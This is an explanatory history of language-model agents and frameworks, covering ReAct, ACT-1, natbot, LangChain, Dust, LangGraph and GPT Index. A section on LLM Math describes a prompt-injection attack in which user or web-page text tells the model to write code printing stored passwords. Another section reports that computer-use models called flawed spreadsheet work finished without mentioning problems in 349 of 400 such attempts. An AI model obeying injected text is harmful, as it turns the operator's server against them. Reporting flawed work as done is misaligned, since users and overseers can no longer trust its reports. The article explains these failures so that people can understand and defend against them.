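Observation 1:  [the start of the page, with nothing about an eastern sector]
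Action 2:       Lookup[eastern sector]
Observation 2:  [it extends into the High Plains]
Action 3:       Search[High Plains]
Observation 3:  [two different regions have this name]
Thought 4:      I need the one in the United States.
Action 4:       Search[High Plains (United States)]
Observation 4:  [the land rises from about 1,800 to 7,000 ft]
Action 5:       Finish[1,800 to 7,000 ft]
```

A person wrote this example, and the model had to do the same for new questions. The third search would be hard to build into a fixed chain, because the builder would have to foresee that "High Plains" was ambiguous. An agent can read the result and search again.

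### Where reasoning alone did better

Yao and colleagues tested the full-sized PaLM on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from at least two Wikipedia passages, and FEVER, whose claims the model must label as supported, refuted or impossible to judge. To make the comparison fair, they built the prompts for the simpler methods by deleting parts of the same solved examples. They removed the thoughts to make an action-only prompt, and the actions and results to make an ordinary chain-of-thought prompt.

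| Method | HotpotQA | FEVER |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 28.7% | 57.1% |
| Chain of thought | 29.4% | 56.3% |
| Self-consistency, 21 samples | 33.4% | 60.4% |
| Actions only | 25.7% | 58.9% |
| ReAct | 27.4% | 60.9% |
| ReAct, then self-consistency | 35.1% | 62.0% |
| Self-consistency, then ReAct | 34.2% | 64.6% |
| Best system trained for the task | 67.5% | 89.5% |

ReAct beat actions alone on both sets, but on HotpotQA it did worse than a chain of thought with no access to Wikipedia, and slightly worse than asking the model for the answer directly. Access to the right facts did not make up for the accuracy the model lost by working in this format.

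To find out why, Yao and colleagues read 50 correct and 50 incorrect HotpotQA attempts for each method. Invented facts or reasoning caused 56% of the chain-of-thought failures and none of ReAct's. But reasoning errors caused 47% of ReAct's failures, compared with 16% for chain of thought. In one common pattern, the model got stuck repeating the same thoughts and actions. Another 23% of ReAct's failures occurred when a search returned nothing useful and the model had trouble finding a new approach.

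The same reading makes ReAct's deficit look smaller. Invented reasoning or facts appeared in 14% of chain of thought's correct answers, against 6% of ReAct's. Without those answers, the scores are about 25.3% for chain of thought and 25.8% for ReAct. With only 50 attempts of each kind, that is a tie at best, but the adjustment matters to anyone who wants to check how the system reached an answer. Some of the dataset's answers were also out of date. For a question about the size of a hotel, ReAct found the current figure, while the dataset still had an older one.

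The best results came from combining ReAct with a vote among chains of thought. One version ran ReAct first and switched to the vote if ReAct had no answer after seven steps, or five on FEVER. The other started with the vote and switched to ReAct if no answer got half the votes. Both matched the accuracy of a vote among 21 sampled chains of thought while using only three to five.

### Games and shopping

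Thoughts made a larger difference when the task required a long series of actions. ALFWorld is a text game in which the agent follows instructions, such as examining a piece of paper under a desk lamp, in a simulated house that can have more than 50 locations. In WebShop, a simulated shop with 1.18 million real products, the agent has to buy something that fits a description, such as a nightstand with drawers and a nickel finish for under $140.

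| Method | ALFWorld games completed | WebShop purchases meeting every requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Actions only | 45% | 30.1% |
| ReAct | 71% | 40.0% |
| Best trained system in the comparison | 37% | 29.1% |
| Human experts | – | 59.6% |

The prompts contained only one or two solved examples, whereas BUTLER, the trained ALFWorld system, had learned from 100,000 expert demonstrations for each type of task. Without written thoughts, the model often lost track of where things were or failed to break the goal into parts.

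The 71% came from the best of six prompts, though. The average was 57% and the worst was 48%, which was still above the best result for actions alone. Yao and colleagues mention a fine-tuned GPT-2 that did much better than BUTLER from only 3,553 examples, but they left it out because its developers had trained it on all the task types together.

People could also read the agent's thoughts and edit them to correct its behavior. In one game, ReAct failed after writing a false statement about what it had done. After a person deleted that sentence and added a few hints to a later thought, the agent completed the game. With an agent that only acts, the person would have had to type many of the actions by hand.

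Researchers later disputed that the thoughts work for the reason Yao and colleagues gave. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) describes experiments in which ReAct's performance on tasks like ALFWorld depended on how closely the solved examples resembled the new task, rather than on the placing of thoughts between actions or their content. Even replacing words with synonyms could lower the score. This is a serious objection to ReAct as a planning method, but it does not affect the Wikipedia agent's simpler advantage of being able to use a fact it has just looked up.

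In the podcast, Harrison Chase observed that few people still used ReAct's exact prompting format, because models had gained built-in ways to call tools. Programs still ran those calls in a loop, however. Yao thought that people now used the idea "more implicitly" and that having the model write a thought before acting still helped, particularly with unfamiliar tools.

### Prompting or training an agent

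ReAct needed no training, but fine-tuning made it more effective on smaller models. When only prompted, the 8- and 62-billion-parameter versions of PaLM did worse with ReAct than with any of the three simpler methods, because they could not learn both reasoning and acting from a few examples. After Yao and colleagues fine-tuned them on 3,000 successful ReAct attempts, ReAct became the best of the four methods, and the fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model beat every prompting method on the 62-billion-parameter one.

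Prompting was therefore the quick way to get a large model to act, but training could make a much smaller model act better. In September 2022, a company showed a system that operated a real web browser using a model it had trained for the job, and a lone programmer showed one that did so using a written prompt.

### ACT-1, a model trained to use software

Adept, a San Francisco startup, launched publicly in April 2022 with about $65 million in funding. One of its founders, Ashish Vaswani, was the first author of the paper that introduced the transformer, the type of network behind GPT-3. On 14 September the company announced its first large model, which its *ACT-1* (2022) describes as a transformer "trained to use digital tools".

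ACT-1 worked through a Chrome extension. The extension gave the model a custom "rendering" of the visible part of the page, in a form Adept hoped would work across websites. The model could then click, type and scroll, using the buttons, fields and other elements on the page. After each action it received a new view of the page, so the system as a whole was an agent. Adept did not describe the format of the rendering or the training data.

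The evidence for what ACT-1 could do was a set of short videos, several of which The Decoder's *Startup Adept shows off universal AI software control via text input* describes. In one, ACT-1 searched a property site for a house in Houston for a family of four, with a budget of $600,000. In another, it looked for a refrigerator under $1,000 on Craigslist and wrote to the seller through Gmail. It also carried out a task that would normally take more than ten clicks in Salesforce, a program for managing customers. When it made a mistake in a spreadsheet column, a user typed a hint and the model corrected the formula.

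The videos showed that one model could complete tasks of this kind on several different websites, which was impressive in 2022, but they did not show how often it succeeded. Adept published no benchmark or success rate and did not disclose how many attempts it had made for each video. A system that succeeds one time in five has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, and a company would choose a successful attempt for its video. Viewers also could not tell whether the model had been trained on those sites.

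Adept disclosed that it had sped up the videos to make them easier to watch, and wrote that there was much room to make the model faster. Without the original timings, viewers could not judge whether typing a request saved any time. Adept also called the model "highly coachable", but the one corrected formula in the spreadsheet example does not show whether the model would retain the correction the next day.

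ACT-1 was an action model, a model trained to operate software, and not a scaffolding framework like LangChain. Adept had worked mainly on training the model. The Chrome extension was a small piece of scaffolding around ACT-1, but the announcement included nothing that other programmers could build with.

### natbot, a prompt and a browser

Fifteen days later, Nat Friedman, a former chief executive of GitHub, posted a video of GPT-3 operating a browser and published the program, natbot, the same day. The repository was 6.84 kilobytes, according to Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source software. Friedman (2022) said he was inspired by Adept and by an earlier experiment in which Sharif Shameem gave GPT-3 access to Chrome and asked it to buy a pair of AirPods.

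GPT-3 accepted only text, so natbot had to convert each web page into text. Willison (2022) noted the next day that the program opened the browser with Playwright, a tool for controlling browsers from code, and passed GPT-3 a representation of the page's DOM, the structure of elements that a browser builds from the page's code. A modern page can have thousands of elements, and Friedman found that the hardest part was fitting them into a single prompt in a form GPT-3 could read. The program dropped the formatting, replaced pictures with their text descriptions and numbered each link, button and input box.

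The prompt told GPT-3 that it was controlling a browser and listed five commands:

| Command | What the program does |
|---|---|
| `SCROLL UP` | Moves up one page |
| `SCROLL DOWN` | Moves down one page |
| `CLICK X` | Clicks on element X |
| `TYPE X "TEXT"` | Types the text into box X |
| `TYPESUBMIT X "TEXT"` | Types the text into box X and presses Enter |

The rest was mostly practical advice and three solved examples. The advice included starting with a Google search and not clicking on things that were out of view. In slightly shortened form, the first example ends:

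```
OBJECTIVE: Find a 2-bedroom house in Anchorage under $750,000
CURRENT URL: [Google's home page]
YOUR COMMAND: TYPESUBMIT 8 "anchorage redfin"
```

Redfin is a property website, and box 8 is Google's search box. The program filled in the current page, address and objective below the examples, and GPT-3 completed the last line. After carrying out the command, the program read the new page and filled in the template again.

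ReAct added every thought, action and result to its prompt, while natbot's prompt contained only the previous command. This left more room for the web page, but GPT-3 had no record of a link it had tried three steps earlier. The prompt also had no place for reasoning and no command for ending the task. GPT-3 chose each action, but a person or the surrounding program had to decide when the task was done, so natbot met only half of the definition of an agent.

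Friedman called natbot "just a toy" and its results "quite flakey". His list of ideas on the natbot page included a better prompt, chaining several prompts, a better way to turn pages into text, and using more than one browser tab. A user who tried the program on Walmart's site reported that the site blocked it as a bot after about five seconds. Another programmer, who had built something similar, pointed out that simplifying a page removes clues a model could use, and suggested using machine vision to identify buttons and text.

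| | ACT-1 | natbot |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Trained by Adept to use software | GPT-3, with a prompt |
| Input | Custom rendering of the visible page | Simplified text of the visible page, plus the objective, address and last command |
| Actions | Clicking, typing, scrolling and others | Clicking, typing, scrolling |
| Made public | Sped-up videos | A video and the code |
| Success rate | Not published | Not published |

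There are no measurements of natbot or ACT-1, so nobody can say how much better ACT-1 was. ReAct's results on WebShop, a simulated shop, give a rough idea of what prompting could do at the time. ReAct met every requirement in 40% of purchases, but the shop could not block it and its prompt was written for shopping. Natbot had to handle any site on the live web with a more general prompt and no room for reasoning, so its success rate on similar tasks was probably lower.

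Yao and colleagues limited their agents to Wikipedia and WebShop, a simulated shop, partly for safety, since a model with access to the wider web could look up private information or take harmful actions. Natbot had no such limit, and its prompt did not instruct GPT-3 to get confirmation before buying anything. Because Natbot was unreliable, it could make an unwanted purchase if the user was logged in to a shop.

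### What became of Adept

Adept promised an "upcoming technical post" with much more detail about ACT-1, but does not seem to have published it. The index of Adept's blog from April 2022 to August 2024 lists no article on how ACT-1 worked or how well it performed, though it lists technical articles on other subjects, including a method for training on long texts and two smaller models, Persimmon-8B and Fuyu-8B.

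Adept raised another $350 million in March 2023. That November it let the public try ACT-1's successor, ACT-2, in a tool called Workflows. According to Adept (2023), ACT-2 read the pixels on the screen and acted through coordinates and keystrokes, so it could use software that had no readable text version, such as an online map. Users built a workflow as a series of actions like "click" and "type", which made the tool closer to a chain than ACT-1 had been. Adept warned that the tool often needed careful prompting. It reported reliability above 95% for business customers whose workflows it had helped set up, but did not explain how it measured this.

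The company had started by training a model to do everything from one sentence, but by August 2024 it was promoting its own programming language for building web tasks on top of its models. It had adopted scaffolding too, presumably because customers needed the same task to work every time.

In June 2024, Amazon hired Adept's chief executive, David Luan, along with several other founders and employees. Adept had raised over $410 million and was valued at more than $1 billion, according to Reuters' *Amazon lures cofounders from startup Adept to bolster AI efforts* (2024). It continued as a separate company under a new chief executive, and Amazon licensed some of its technology. In March 2025, Luan's group at Amazon released Nova Act, a model and toolkit for building browser agents. Luan left in early 2026, and GeekWire found that four of the five Adept founders who had joined Amazon had left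 by then. Luan wrote that Adept's technology and people "now drive computer-use efforts at every major lab". This is a founder's view of his own company, though at least two of the other founders did go on to Meta.

### Computer use in late 2026

Models can now do much of what Adept promised in its ACT-1 videos. Artificial Analysis' *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026) reports a test of 52 tasks in the web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint. The models saw only screenshots and could act only by clicking and typing in a browser. GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Opus 5.5 each scored 98%. Most of the points they lost were on two tasks that involved following a drawn line.

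The test combined the two approaches of 2022. The models had learned to use computers in training, and a scaffold ran them in a loop much like the one above. It gave them 15 browser tools, a tool for running several actions in one call, and another for finishing. Most tasks allowed 120 turns. Several models, including Terra and Opus 5.5, lost no points through errors in clicking, typing or saving. The remaining errors came mostly from misreading the screen.

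The models were much worse at noticing those errors. Across the models tested, 400 finished attempts lost points, and in 349 of them the model reported the work as done without mentioning any problem. A score of 98% is an average that includes partial credit, so it doesn't mean 98% of the files were perfect. For someone who relies on a spreadsheet, one wrong number in a file that the agent calls finished may be worse than an obvious failure.

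Scores are lower on broader tests. OSWorld is a benchmark of tasks on an ordinary desktop computer, and OSWorld 2.0 is its successor. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 and took about 40 minutes per task, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes. To see where agents go wrong, Dong (2026) divided more than 300 tasks into over 2,800 smaller goals in *OSWorld-Pro*. Claude Opus 5 scored 75.7% on OSWorld-Pro, compared with 83.4% on the original OSWorld. Dong found that failures across models included clicking in the wrong place and taking actions unrelated to the current goal.

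Some of these failures may be due to faulty tests. Qian (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, checked 150 attempts that five benchmarks had marked as failed and found that 15.3% of the verdicts were wrong, because the scoring program had rejected a valid solution or the task was broken. If that rate applied to a benchmark on which an agent scored 75%, correcting for it would raise the score to nearly 79%. But Qian checked only failures, and a benchmark can also pass work that it should have failed. Among the real failures, poor planning and failure to check results were more common than errors in carrying out an action.

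Using software through a browser is often expensive for a model, even where browser agents work well. Artificial Analysis gave the models the same office files, but with tools for running code and viewing images instead of a browser. The best models scored two to three points higher. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $0.94 with code and $2.90 in the browser, and one by Terra cost about $0.09 with code and $0.17 in the browser.

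## LangChain and the packaging of common patterns

In October 2022, natbot and Self-Ask were separate programs, each with its own code for filling in a prompt, calling GPT-3 and finding a command in the completion. A programmer who wanted to use ideas from both had to reconcile their code first. LangChain put such code into one library so that programmers would not have to rewrite it for every project.

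A small scaffold doesn't need a library. This script gets a model to suggest a company name:

```
template = "What is a good name for a company that makes {product}?"
prompt   = template.format(product="colourful socks")
name     = call_model(prompt)
```

The example is adapted from LangChain's *Quickstart Guide*, where the model suggests "Feetful of Fun".

A framework is a library of ready-made parts for building scaffolds. It gives every model the same interface for sending prompts and receiving completions, so a builder can switch from one company's model to another's by changing a line or two of code. Frameworks usually also include complete programs, such as one that answers questions about a set of documents. A newcomer can run such a program without understanding how it works, but will need that understanding to change it.

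### From meetups to a Python package

While Harrison Chase was an engineer at Robust Intelligence, a machine-learning startup, he and three colleagues used a company hackathon to build a bot that answered questions about the firm's Notion pages and Slack messages. In August and September 2022, knowing he would soon leave the company, he went to meetups for people interested in generative AI. Few attendees were building with language models yet. Chase told Latent Space that those few had a lot of code in common, and he thought collecting the common parts would make a good side project.

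Most of them were working on startups, for example to let people query databases in plain English, so he could not use their code as a guide. He took his examples from papers and open-source projects instead. The first release contained three complete programs: NatBot, based on Friedman's browser program; Self-Ask with a search engine; and LLM Math, which used Python for arithmetic. These reflected what was public that autumn, which was not necessarily what people at the meetups most wanted to build.

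The package contained little else. Its first commit, the first saved version of the code, was a thin wrapper around `format`, the Python function that the script above uses to fill the blanks in a string. *Reflections on Three Years of Building LangChain* (Chase, 2025) gives the original package's length as 800 lines, with a question mark after the number. The package worked with three companies' models, according to *LangChain's Second Birthday* (Chase, 2024), and its tagline was "connect LLMs [large language models] to external sources of computation and data".

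Contributors soon repackaged other people's programs in the same way. In December 2022, the user andersenchen added a chain based on another developer's published fact-checker. The accompanying note in the project's *Commit Graph* describes the chain as working "pretty well" and includes a manual check of one of its answers, about egg-laying mammals. New ideas reached users within weeks this way, though often with little testing.

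### LLM Math step by step

LLM Math grew out of a prompt that Riley Goodside (2022) posted on Twitter on 10 September 2022. It began "You are GPT-3, and you can't do math" and told the model to write Python code for calculations. Goodside ran the code by hand in a Python session and pasted the result back into the prompt. As Goodside acknowledged, the idea was not new, but earlier versions had relied on fine-tuning, while this one needed only instructions. A similar prompt used Google results to find out whether the singer Harry Styles was single.

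LangChain automated the pasting. The module "heavily borrowed" from a script that a user called amasad had put on the coding site Replit, according to LangChain's *llm_math*. A worked example in LangChain's *LLM Math* goes like this:

| Step | Text at this step |
|---|---|
| The program puts the user's question into the template | What is 13 raised to the .3432 power? |
| The model writes code | `import math` and, on the next line, `print(math.pow(13, .3432))` |
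| Python runs the code | 2.4116004626599237 |
| The program returns what the code printed | Answer: 2.4116004626599237 |

The template includes a solved example, 37593 × 67, set out as a question, code, the code's output and an answer. To keep the model from making up the output, LangChain ends the completion at the marker that introduces the output, just as an agent's program stops the model at "Observation".

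If the completion begins with Python code, the program runs the code and returns the printed output. If it begins with "Answer:", the program returns the text unchanged. Any other beginning causes an error.

The program has to accept a bare answer because the prompt offers the model two formats. In the copy on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, one format includes code for hard calculations, and a simpler one without code is for everything else. The model selects the format, so if it uses the simpler one for a hard calculation, the program passes its guess straight to the user. The same prompt describes GPT-3 as having an "annoying tendency to just make up highly specific, but wrong, answers".

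Even when the model writes code, it has to translate the question into the right formula. LLM Math doesn't check the formula, so if the model misreads the question, the answer can be wrong even if it is calculated precisely.

LLM Math calls the model only once, so it is not a chain in Wu and colleagues' sense. In LangChain, however, "chain" meant almost any fixed sequence that included a prompt and a model.

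### Running code that a model wrote

As the thread spread, Goodside warned that the prompt would "gladly delete your hard drive if asked" and told people to run it only in a sandbox, a closed-off environment where a program can't harm the rest of the computer.

The danger arises because a template combines the builder's instructions and the user's text into a single string, and the model cannot reliably tell them apart. A user can enter an instruction instead of a question, such as one to ignore the sum and write code that prints the passwords stored on the machine. If a company had put LLM Math behind a public website, that code would have run on the company's server.

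Programmers began calling this kind of attack prompt injection in September 2022, a month before LangChain came out. A public vulnerability report later described how an attacker could use LLM Math to run code of their choice.

The hostile text can come from a web page as well as from the user. An agent with a search engine or a browser adds web pages to its own prompt, and anybody can publish one.

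LangChain no longer recommends LLM Math. Its *LLMMathChain* gives a replacement in which the model can only send a one-line mathematical expression to a calculator that has no access to the rest of Python. A related chain for symbolic mathematics requires the builder to state whether to allow "dangerous requests". LangChain strongly discourages allowing them unless the builder fully trusts the input.

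These measures limit the damage an injected instruction can do, but they don't stop the model from following it. A restricted calculator is safe because it can only calculate. An agent that can send email or change files lacks that protection, and many useful agents need those abilities. LangChain now sells sandboxes for code that an agent writes, listed in the product menu on the page of its October 2026 article *How to build evidence-grounded agent memory with OpenWiki and Graphs*.

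### Templates, wrappers, chains and executors

Besides complete programs, LangChain supplied the parts for building new ones:

| Part | What it does |
|---|---|
| Prompt template | Holds the fixed text of a prompt and names its blanks |
| Model wrapper | Sends a prompt to a particular model and returns the completion |
| Output parser | Turns the completion into data that other code can use |
| Chain | Runs a template, a model and any further steps in a set order |
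| Memory | Keeps earlier messages or results for later prompts |
| Tool | Gives an agent access to outside software, such as a search engine |
| Agent | Uses a model to choose the next tool and what to send to it |
| Agent executor | Runs the chosen tool, returns the result to the agent and repeats |

A template can do slightly more than Python's `format` because it lists its blanks. The LLM Math template has one blank, `question`, so the chain that uses it can determine which input is required. PromptChainer named its nodes' inputs in the same way.

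LangChain added agents in November 2022. It divides the loop that ran ReAct between an agent and its executor. The agent consists of the prompt, the model and the parser that together produce an instruction such as `Search[High Plains]`. The executor is the `repeat` around them, which Latent Space calls "basically the while loop", along with controls such as a time limit.

Chase used questions about a database to explain the choice between a chain and an agent. A chain looks up which tables seem relevant, has the model write a query in SQL, the standard database language, runs the query and turns the result into an answer. This works for ordinary questions but fails if the user types only "hi", the look-up finds the wrong tables, or the query contains an error and won't run. An agent that can use each of these steps as a separate tool can look at the error and try another query, but it is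 slower, more expensive and harder to control. Chase advised starting with a chain and letting the model make decisions only where the chain keeps failing.

A less familiar part of LangChain, the example selector, stored solved examples and put the ones most relevant to the current input into a few-shot prompt. Chase thought too few people used it. Choosing examples well was probably worthwhile, since Zhao and colleagues' results had changed greatly with the order of just four examples.

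LangChain's memory feature was a major reason developers adopted the library early on, according to Latent Space. OpenAI did not offer developers a chat API until March 2023, four months after ChatGPT came out. Until then, LangChain saved chatbot builders the work of resending the conversation with each prompt.

OpenAI later took over some of this work. Its chat interface accepted a list of messages, which made LangChain's ready-made conversation chain less useful. In June 2023, OpenAI introduced function calling, which let a model request a tool in a set format, so developers had less need for output parsers to find commands in free text. Chase said several parts that had once been very important had "kind of diminished a bit".

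### Same interface, different behaviour

Easy switching between models was one of LangChain's promised benefits, and in 2023 Chase still considered it one of the main ones. He expected many models to be good at different things and did not want users to be stuck with one. But he also said that "prompts don't really transfer" between models. The wrapper gives every model the same interface, which takes a string and returns a string, so a builder can change models with one line of code. But the new model may not number its list, stop in the right place or choose the same tool, so the builder then has an unknown amount of work to do on the prompts.

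LangChain's parts were also harder to combine than its advertising implied. *LLM Applications*, an outside developer's comparison from January 2023, gives LangChain's tagline as "Building applications with LLMs through composability". By the autumn of that year, Chase said that users could easily replace a part inside a chain, but conceded that the chains themselves had not really been composable. LangChain's early tools for joining chains or choosing between them were "clunky".

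### Dust and the case against writing code

Stanislas Polu's Dust appeared in the same months as LangChain and was based on a similar belief. In its statement of purpose, Dust describes the abilities of existing models as "heavily under utilized" and presents the platform as a way to get them into more products. Unlike LangChain, which gave programmers a larger set of code to work with, Dust was meant to reduce the amount of code they had to write.

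A Dust app is a series of blocks that run in order. Each block outputs JSON, a standard text format for structured data, and any later block can refer to that output by name. According to Dust's documentation, some blocks call a model, others run a short piece of JavaScript, and a data-source block searches a collection of documents. A map block and a reduce block run the blocks between them on each item in a list, much as the presentation feedback chain did with Alex's three problems. A while block repeats the blocks inside it until a condition is met, up to 32 times.

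Dust's *Developer Platform overview* argues that code is the wrong level at which to design such apps. A sensible builder tests a new prompt on perhaps six examples at once, to avoid fitting it to one of them. An app with three model calls then needs 18 calls for every test:

```
3 calls per example × 6 examples = 18 calls
```

Running 18 calls one after another is slow, so programmers write code to run them in parallel. This mixes the app's logic with the scheduling code, and every new idea means rewriting both. The output of 18 calls is also too much to read on the screen, so programmers stop recording it and can't check what each step produced. The prompts keep changing too, and an earlier version that worked better may be lost.

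Dust's blocks deal with all three problems. Because each block has a defined beginning and end, the platform can run the examples in parallel without any code from the builder. It can also save every block's output and every version of the app. Ought's ICE served some of the same purposes, but it recorded ordinary Python programs and left their structure to the programmer.

Dust's builders said that using Dust meant giving up the "total flexibility" of ordinary code. They did not intend the platform for a product's business logic or for people who could not program.

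*LLM Applications* described Dust as easy to start with and praised its record of past runs, but said Dust did not feel quite ready for production use. It called LangChain the "go-to" library for a developer because LangChain fitted easily into other Python code. This is one developer's opinion of two very young products, but it points to a practical difference. A company could add LangChain to an existing Python program, whereas Dust ran apps on its own platform.

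### "LangChain is Pointless"

Complaints about LangChain began early. *Updates on 2023/2/28* (2023) called LangChain the best-known tool of its kind but reported finding none of these tools "appealing enough to adopt, let alone pay for". In July 2023, two critical posts, *LangChain is Pointless* and *The Problem with LangChain*, drew long discussions on the programmers' forum Hacker News.

Many critics objected that the library wrapped simple operations in complicated abstractions. Octomind's *Why we no longer use LangChain for building our AI agents* illustrates this with a program that translates a word into Italian. The program takes one class and one function call with OpenAI's own library. The LangChain version does roughly the same thing with three classes and four function calls, and the programmer must learn what a prompt template, an output parser and a chain are.

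This example is weak evidence against a framework, because nobody needs one for a single call. Chase agreed that calling a model directly would then be "the cleanest and simplest thing to do". He compared the argument to an old one about libraries that let programmers use a database without writing SQL. Such a layer is a nuisance in a small program but may be worth the trouble in a large one.

Octomind's experience with a large program is more damaging to the case for LangChain. The company, which builds software that tests websites, used LangChain in production for more than 12 months before removing it in 2024. LangChain helped at first, when Octomind's needs were simple. Later, the programmers wanted one agent to start others and communicate with them, and they wanted to change an agent's available tools during a run. LangChain gave them no way to observe an agent's state from outside,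 so they cut back their plans to fit the library. They were spending as much time understanding and debugging LangChain as on new features.

Engineers at Microsoft (2024) also became more cautious about LangChain. One had strongly advocated it in early 2023, but Microsoft's post says that they could "no longer give it an unqualified endorsement" for any given project. The engineers advised builders to try a simple fixed sequence of steps before an agent, if only to have a baseline.

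None of these accounts includes a measurement, such as how long a team took to build the same feature with and without LangChain. People who abandon a tool also have more reason to write about it than satisfied users do. Still, Octomind's explanation makes sense. It points out that good abstractions are difficult to design even for well-understood problems, and that in 2022 nobody knew what a typical agent would look like. The post's writer also admits that they would not have done any better than LangChain's developers at the time.

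Hidden prompts were a more specific complaint. A ready-made chain contains a prompt that someone else wrote, often for an older model, and that the user may never see. Since small changes in a prompt can have large effects, a user who gets poor answers needs to see the exact text the model received. Looking back in 2025, Chase accepted this criticism and listed hidden prompts among the faults LangChain could fix, along with updates that broke users' programs, a bloated package, conflicts with other software and outdated documentation.

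Soon after the July posts, LangChain released the Expression Language, a notation for joining parts in the order in which they run:

```
chain = template | model | parser
```

In Chase's view, this notation finally made chains composable and let users see what was happening inside them. Octomind used the same notation in its example of needless complexity, and complained in its post that LangChain had changed the meaning of an ordinary Python symbol, the vertical bar. Both views can be right, because a short notation shows the order of the steps clearly but doesn't show how each step works, and Octomind's programmers needed to change how the steps worked.

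### LangSmith and LangGraph

A popular comment on Hacker News held that joining model calls together was only 5% of the work, and that the rest was improving prompts and preparing data. Chase thought 5% might be a little low but agreed that prompts and data were the hard part, and said this was partly why LangChain had built LangSmith. Work on LangSmith had started at the beginning of 2023, so it was not a reply to the July critics. Customers began testing it that summer.

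Once a builder sets three configuration values, LangSmith records a trace, which is a log of the input and output of every step. Chase said that nobody looks at the traces 95% of the time, but that they are useful in the 5% when something goes wrong. Users of an early version kept copying prompts from their traces into OpenAI's test page to try changes, so LangChain added a page for this to LangSmith.

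The traces can also become test cases. If a user marks an answer with a thumbs down, the builder can add that run to a collection of examples and test later versions on it. Ordinary code can check some things, such as whether an output is valid JSON. For others, such as whether an answer is factually right, a second model compares the output with a known answer. Chase did not trust the exact scores from these comparisons, but he used them to decide which 10 answers out of 100 to read. LangSmith also works for programs that don't use LangChain, so it could keep customers who had given up on the library.

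LangGraph was the more direct response to the complaints. Chase wrote in 2025 that with the original library "we traded power for ease of use". The interfaces that helped people start got in their way when they had to adapt a program for real customers. Development of LangGraph began in summer 2023, and MoveTheNeedle.news' *LangChain raises $300m in Series C to expand its AI agent platform* (2026) dates its launch to January 2024.

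In LangGraph, the developer defines each step as a function and states which steps can follow it, including branches and loops back to earlier steps. LangGraph adds no prompts of its own. It saves the state of a run as it goes, so a long task can resume after a crash, or pause until a person approves the next step.

The replacement for LLM Math shows the difference. It has three steps, which always run in this order:

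```
call_tool → execute_tool → call_model → end
```

For the question "What is 551368 divided by 82", the first model call produces a request to the calculator, `551368 / 82`. The program runs the calculator, which returns 6724.0. A second model call receives the question and the result, and writes "551368 divided by 82 equals 6724." A setting on the first call forces the model to use a tool, so it can no longer guess the answer to a hard calculation that it has misjudged as easy.

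This version needs two model calls instead of one and several dozen lines of code instead of a few. In return, the builder can see every step, add another tool, or change the order. Chase acknowledged that LangGraph was harder to learn, and many people kept using the original library.

### Version 1.0 and after

On 20 October 2025, LangChain released version 1.0 of its library, rebuilt around the same kind of agent loop that ReAct used. Models now learn in training how to request tools, so the prompt no longer needs solved examples to show the format. The new library runs on LangGraph and supports middleware, which is code that a builder can insert into the loop, for example to change the model's input before each call.

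LangChain dropped most of its ready-made chains in the change. It moved the old library into a separate package, `langchain-classic`, and plans to remove LLM Math from that package in version 2.0. Dust has also given up its original design. According to its documentation, Dust is retiring Dust Apps, nobody can create new ones, and only those from before October 2025 still work.

In Sequoia Capital's *Context Engineering Our Way to Long-Horizon Agents*, Chase explained why he thought the old designs became less common. When LangChain began, models took in text and returned text, and builders could make hardly anything more complicated than a single prompt or a chain. Later models could choose between actions, but builders still had to set much of the structure around them in advance. During 2025, he said, models became good enough to run in a simple loop and make most decisions themselves.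 Builders then focused on the tools, the instructions and choosing what the model sees at each point.

He therefore distinguishes a framework, which supplies parts for the builder to arrange, from a harness, which is a nearly complete agent with most of the choices already made. LangChain's own harness, Deep Agents, comes with a planning tool, tools for reading and writing files, and a way to shorten the record of a run when it is about to fill the context window. All of this is still scaffolding in the sense of code around a model, and much of it deals with the context limit that GPT-3's users faced. A harness also has to suit its model. Anthropic and OpenAI train their models on different tools for editing files, so it remains difficult to make models interchangeable.

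Latent Space gives January 2023 as the company's date of incorporation, while Chase wrote that the founders started it in February. The company grew quickly, and on the day of the 1.0 release it announced $125 million in funding at a valuation of $1.25 billion. In August 2026 it introduced Managed Deep Agents, a service that runs customers' agents for them.

In November 2026, LangChain raised another $300 million at a valuation of $3 billion, in a round led by CapitalG, an investment fund owned by Google's parent company. The money is for LangSmith, according to *LangChain raises $300m at a $3bn valuation, led by CapitalG* (Dina, 2026). LangSmith now covers running and governing agents as well as tracing and testing them, and LangChain counts more than 7,000 organisations as users. The company also says that LangSmith cut the time Workday, a business software maker, takes to deploy a new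 agent from five months to under a day. This is the seller's own figure, and it doesn't show how much of the five months was work that LangSmith replaced.

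## GPT Index and texts too long for the model

LangChain made it easier to fill in a prompt, but the finished prompt still had to fit into the context window. Jerry Liu ran into this limit in autumn 2022. He had worked on the same team as Chase at Robust Intelligence for about two years. In *RAG Is A Hack*, a 2023 Latent Space interview, Liu recalls going on holiday the day after the company's hackathon and coming back to find that Chase had started LangChain. Liu also began experimenting with GPT-3 and wanted it to answer questions about large amounts of text, but its window then held 4,096 tokens.

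Liu wanted to give GPT-3 access to a much larger body of text without retraining the model. He built an index, a data structure that helps a program find the relevant parts of a text and put them into a prompt. He published the first version as GPT Tree Index on 5 November and announced it four days later.

### A tree of summaries

The program first cuts the text into chunks. GPT-3 summarises the chunks in groups, then summarises groups of those summaries, and continues until the remaining summaries fit into one prompt. With 1,000 chunks and groups of ten, the tree looks like this:

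```
1,000 chunks → 100 summaries → 10 summaries
```

Building the tree takes 110 calls, one for each summary. The program then saves the tree to a file and doesn't have to build it again.

To answer a question, the program starts at the top and has GPT-3 choose a branch by number. A made-up prompt for this step might read:

```
Question: What did the author do after Y Combinator?
(1) The author's childhood and first computer programs
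(2) How the author founded and ran Y Combinator
(3) How the author left the company and took up painting
The number of the summary most likely to contain the answer is:
```

If GPT-3 writes "3", the program shows it the ten summaries under that branch, and then the ten chunks under the summary it picks. After these three choices, GPT-3 answers the question from the selected chunk in a fourth call. GPT-3 chooses what to read, but the depth of the tree fixes the number of steps, so the search is closer to a chain with many branches than to an agent.

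Reading all the chunks one at a time would take 1,000 calls for every question. Liu justified the tree by noting that log N is better than N: with a tree, the work per question grows much more slowly than the text. He also wanted to limit his monthly spending, and he thought that human brains organised information in a similar way, though he marked that claim "citation needed".

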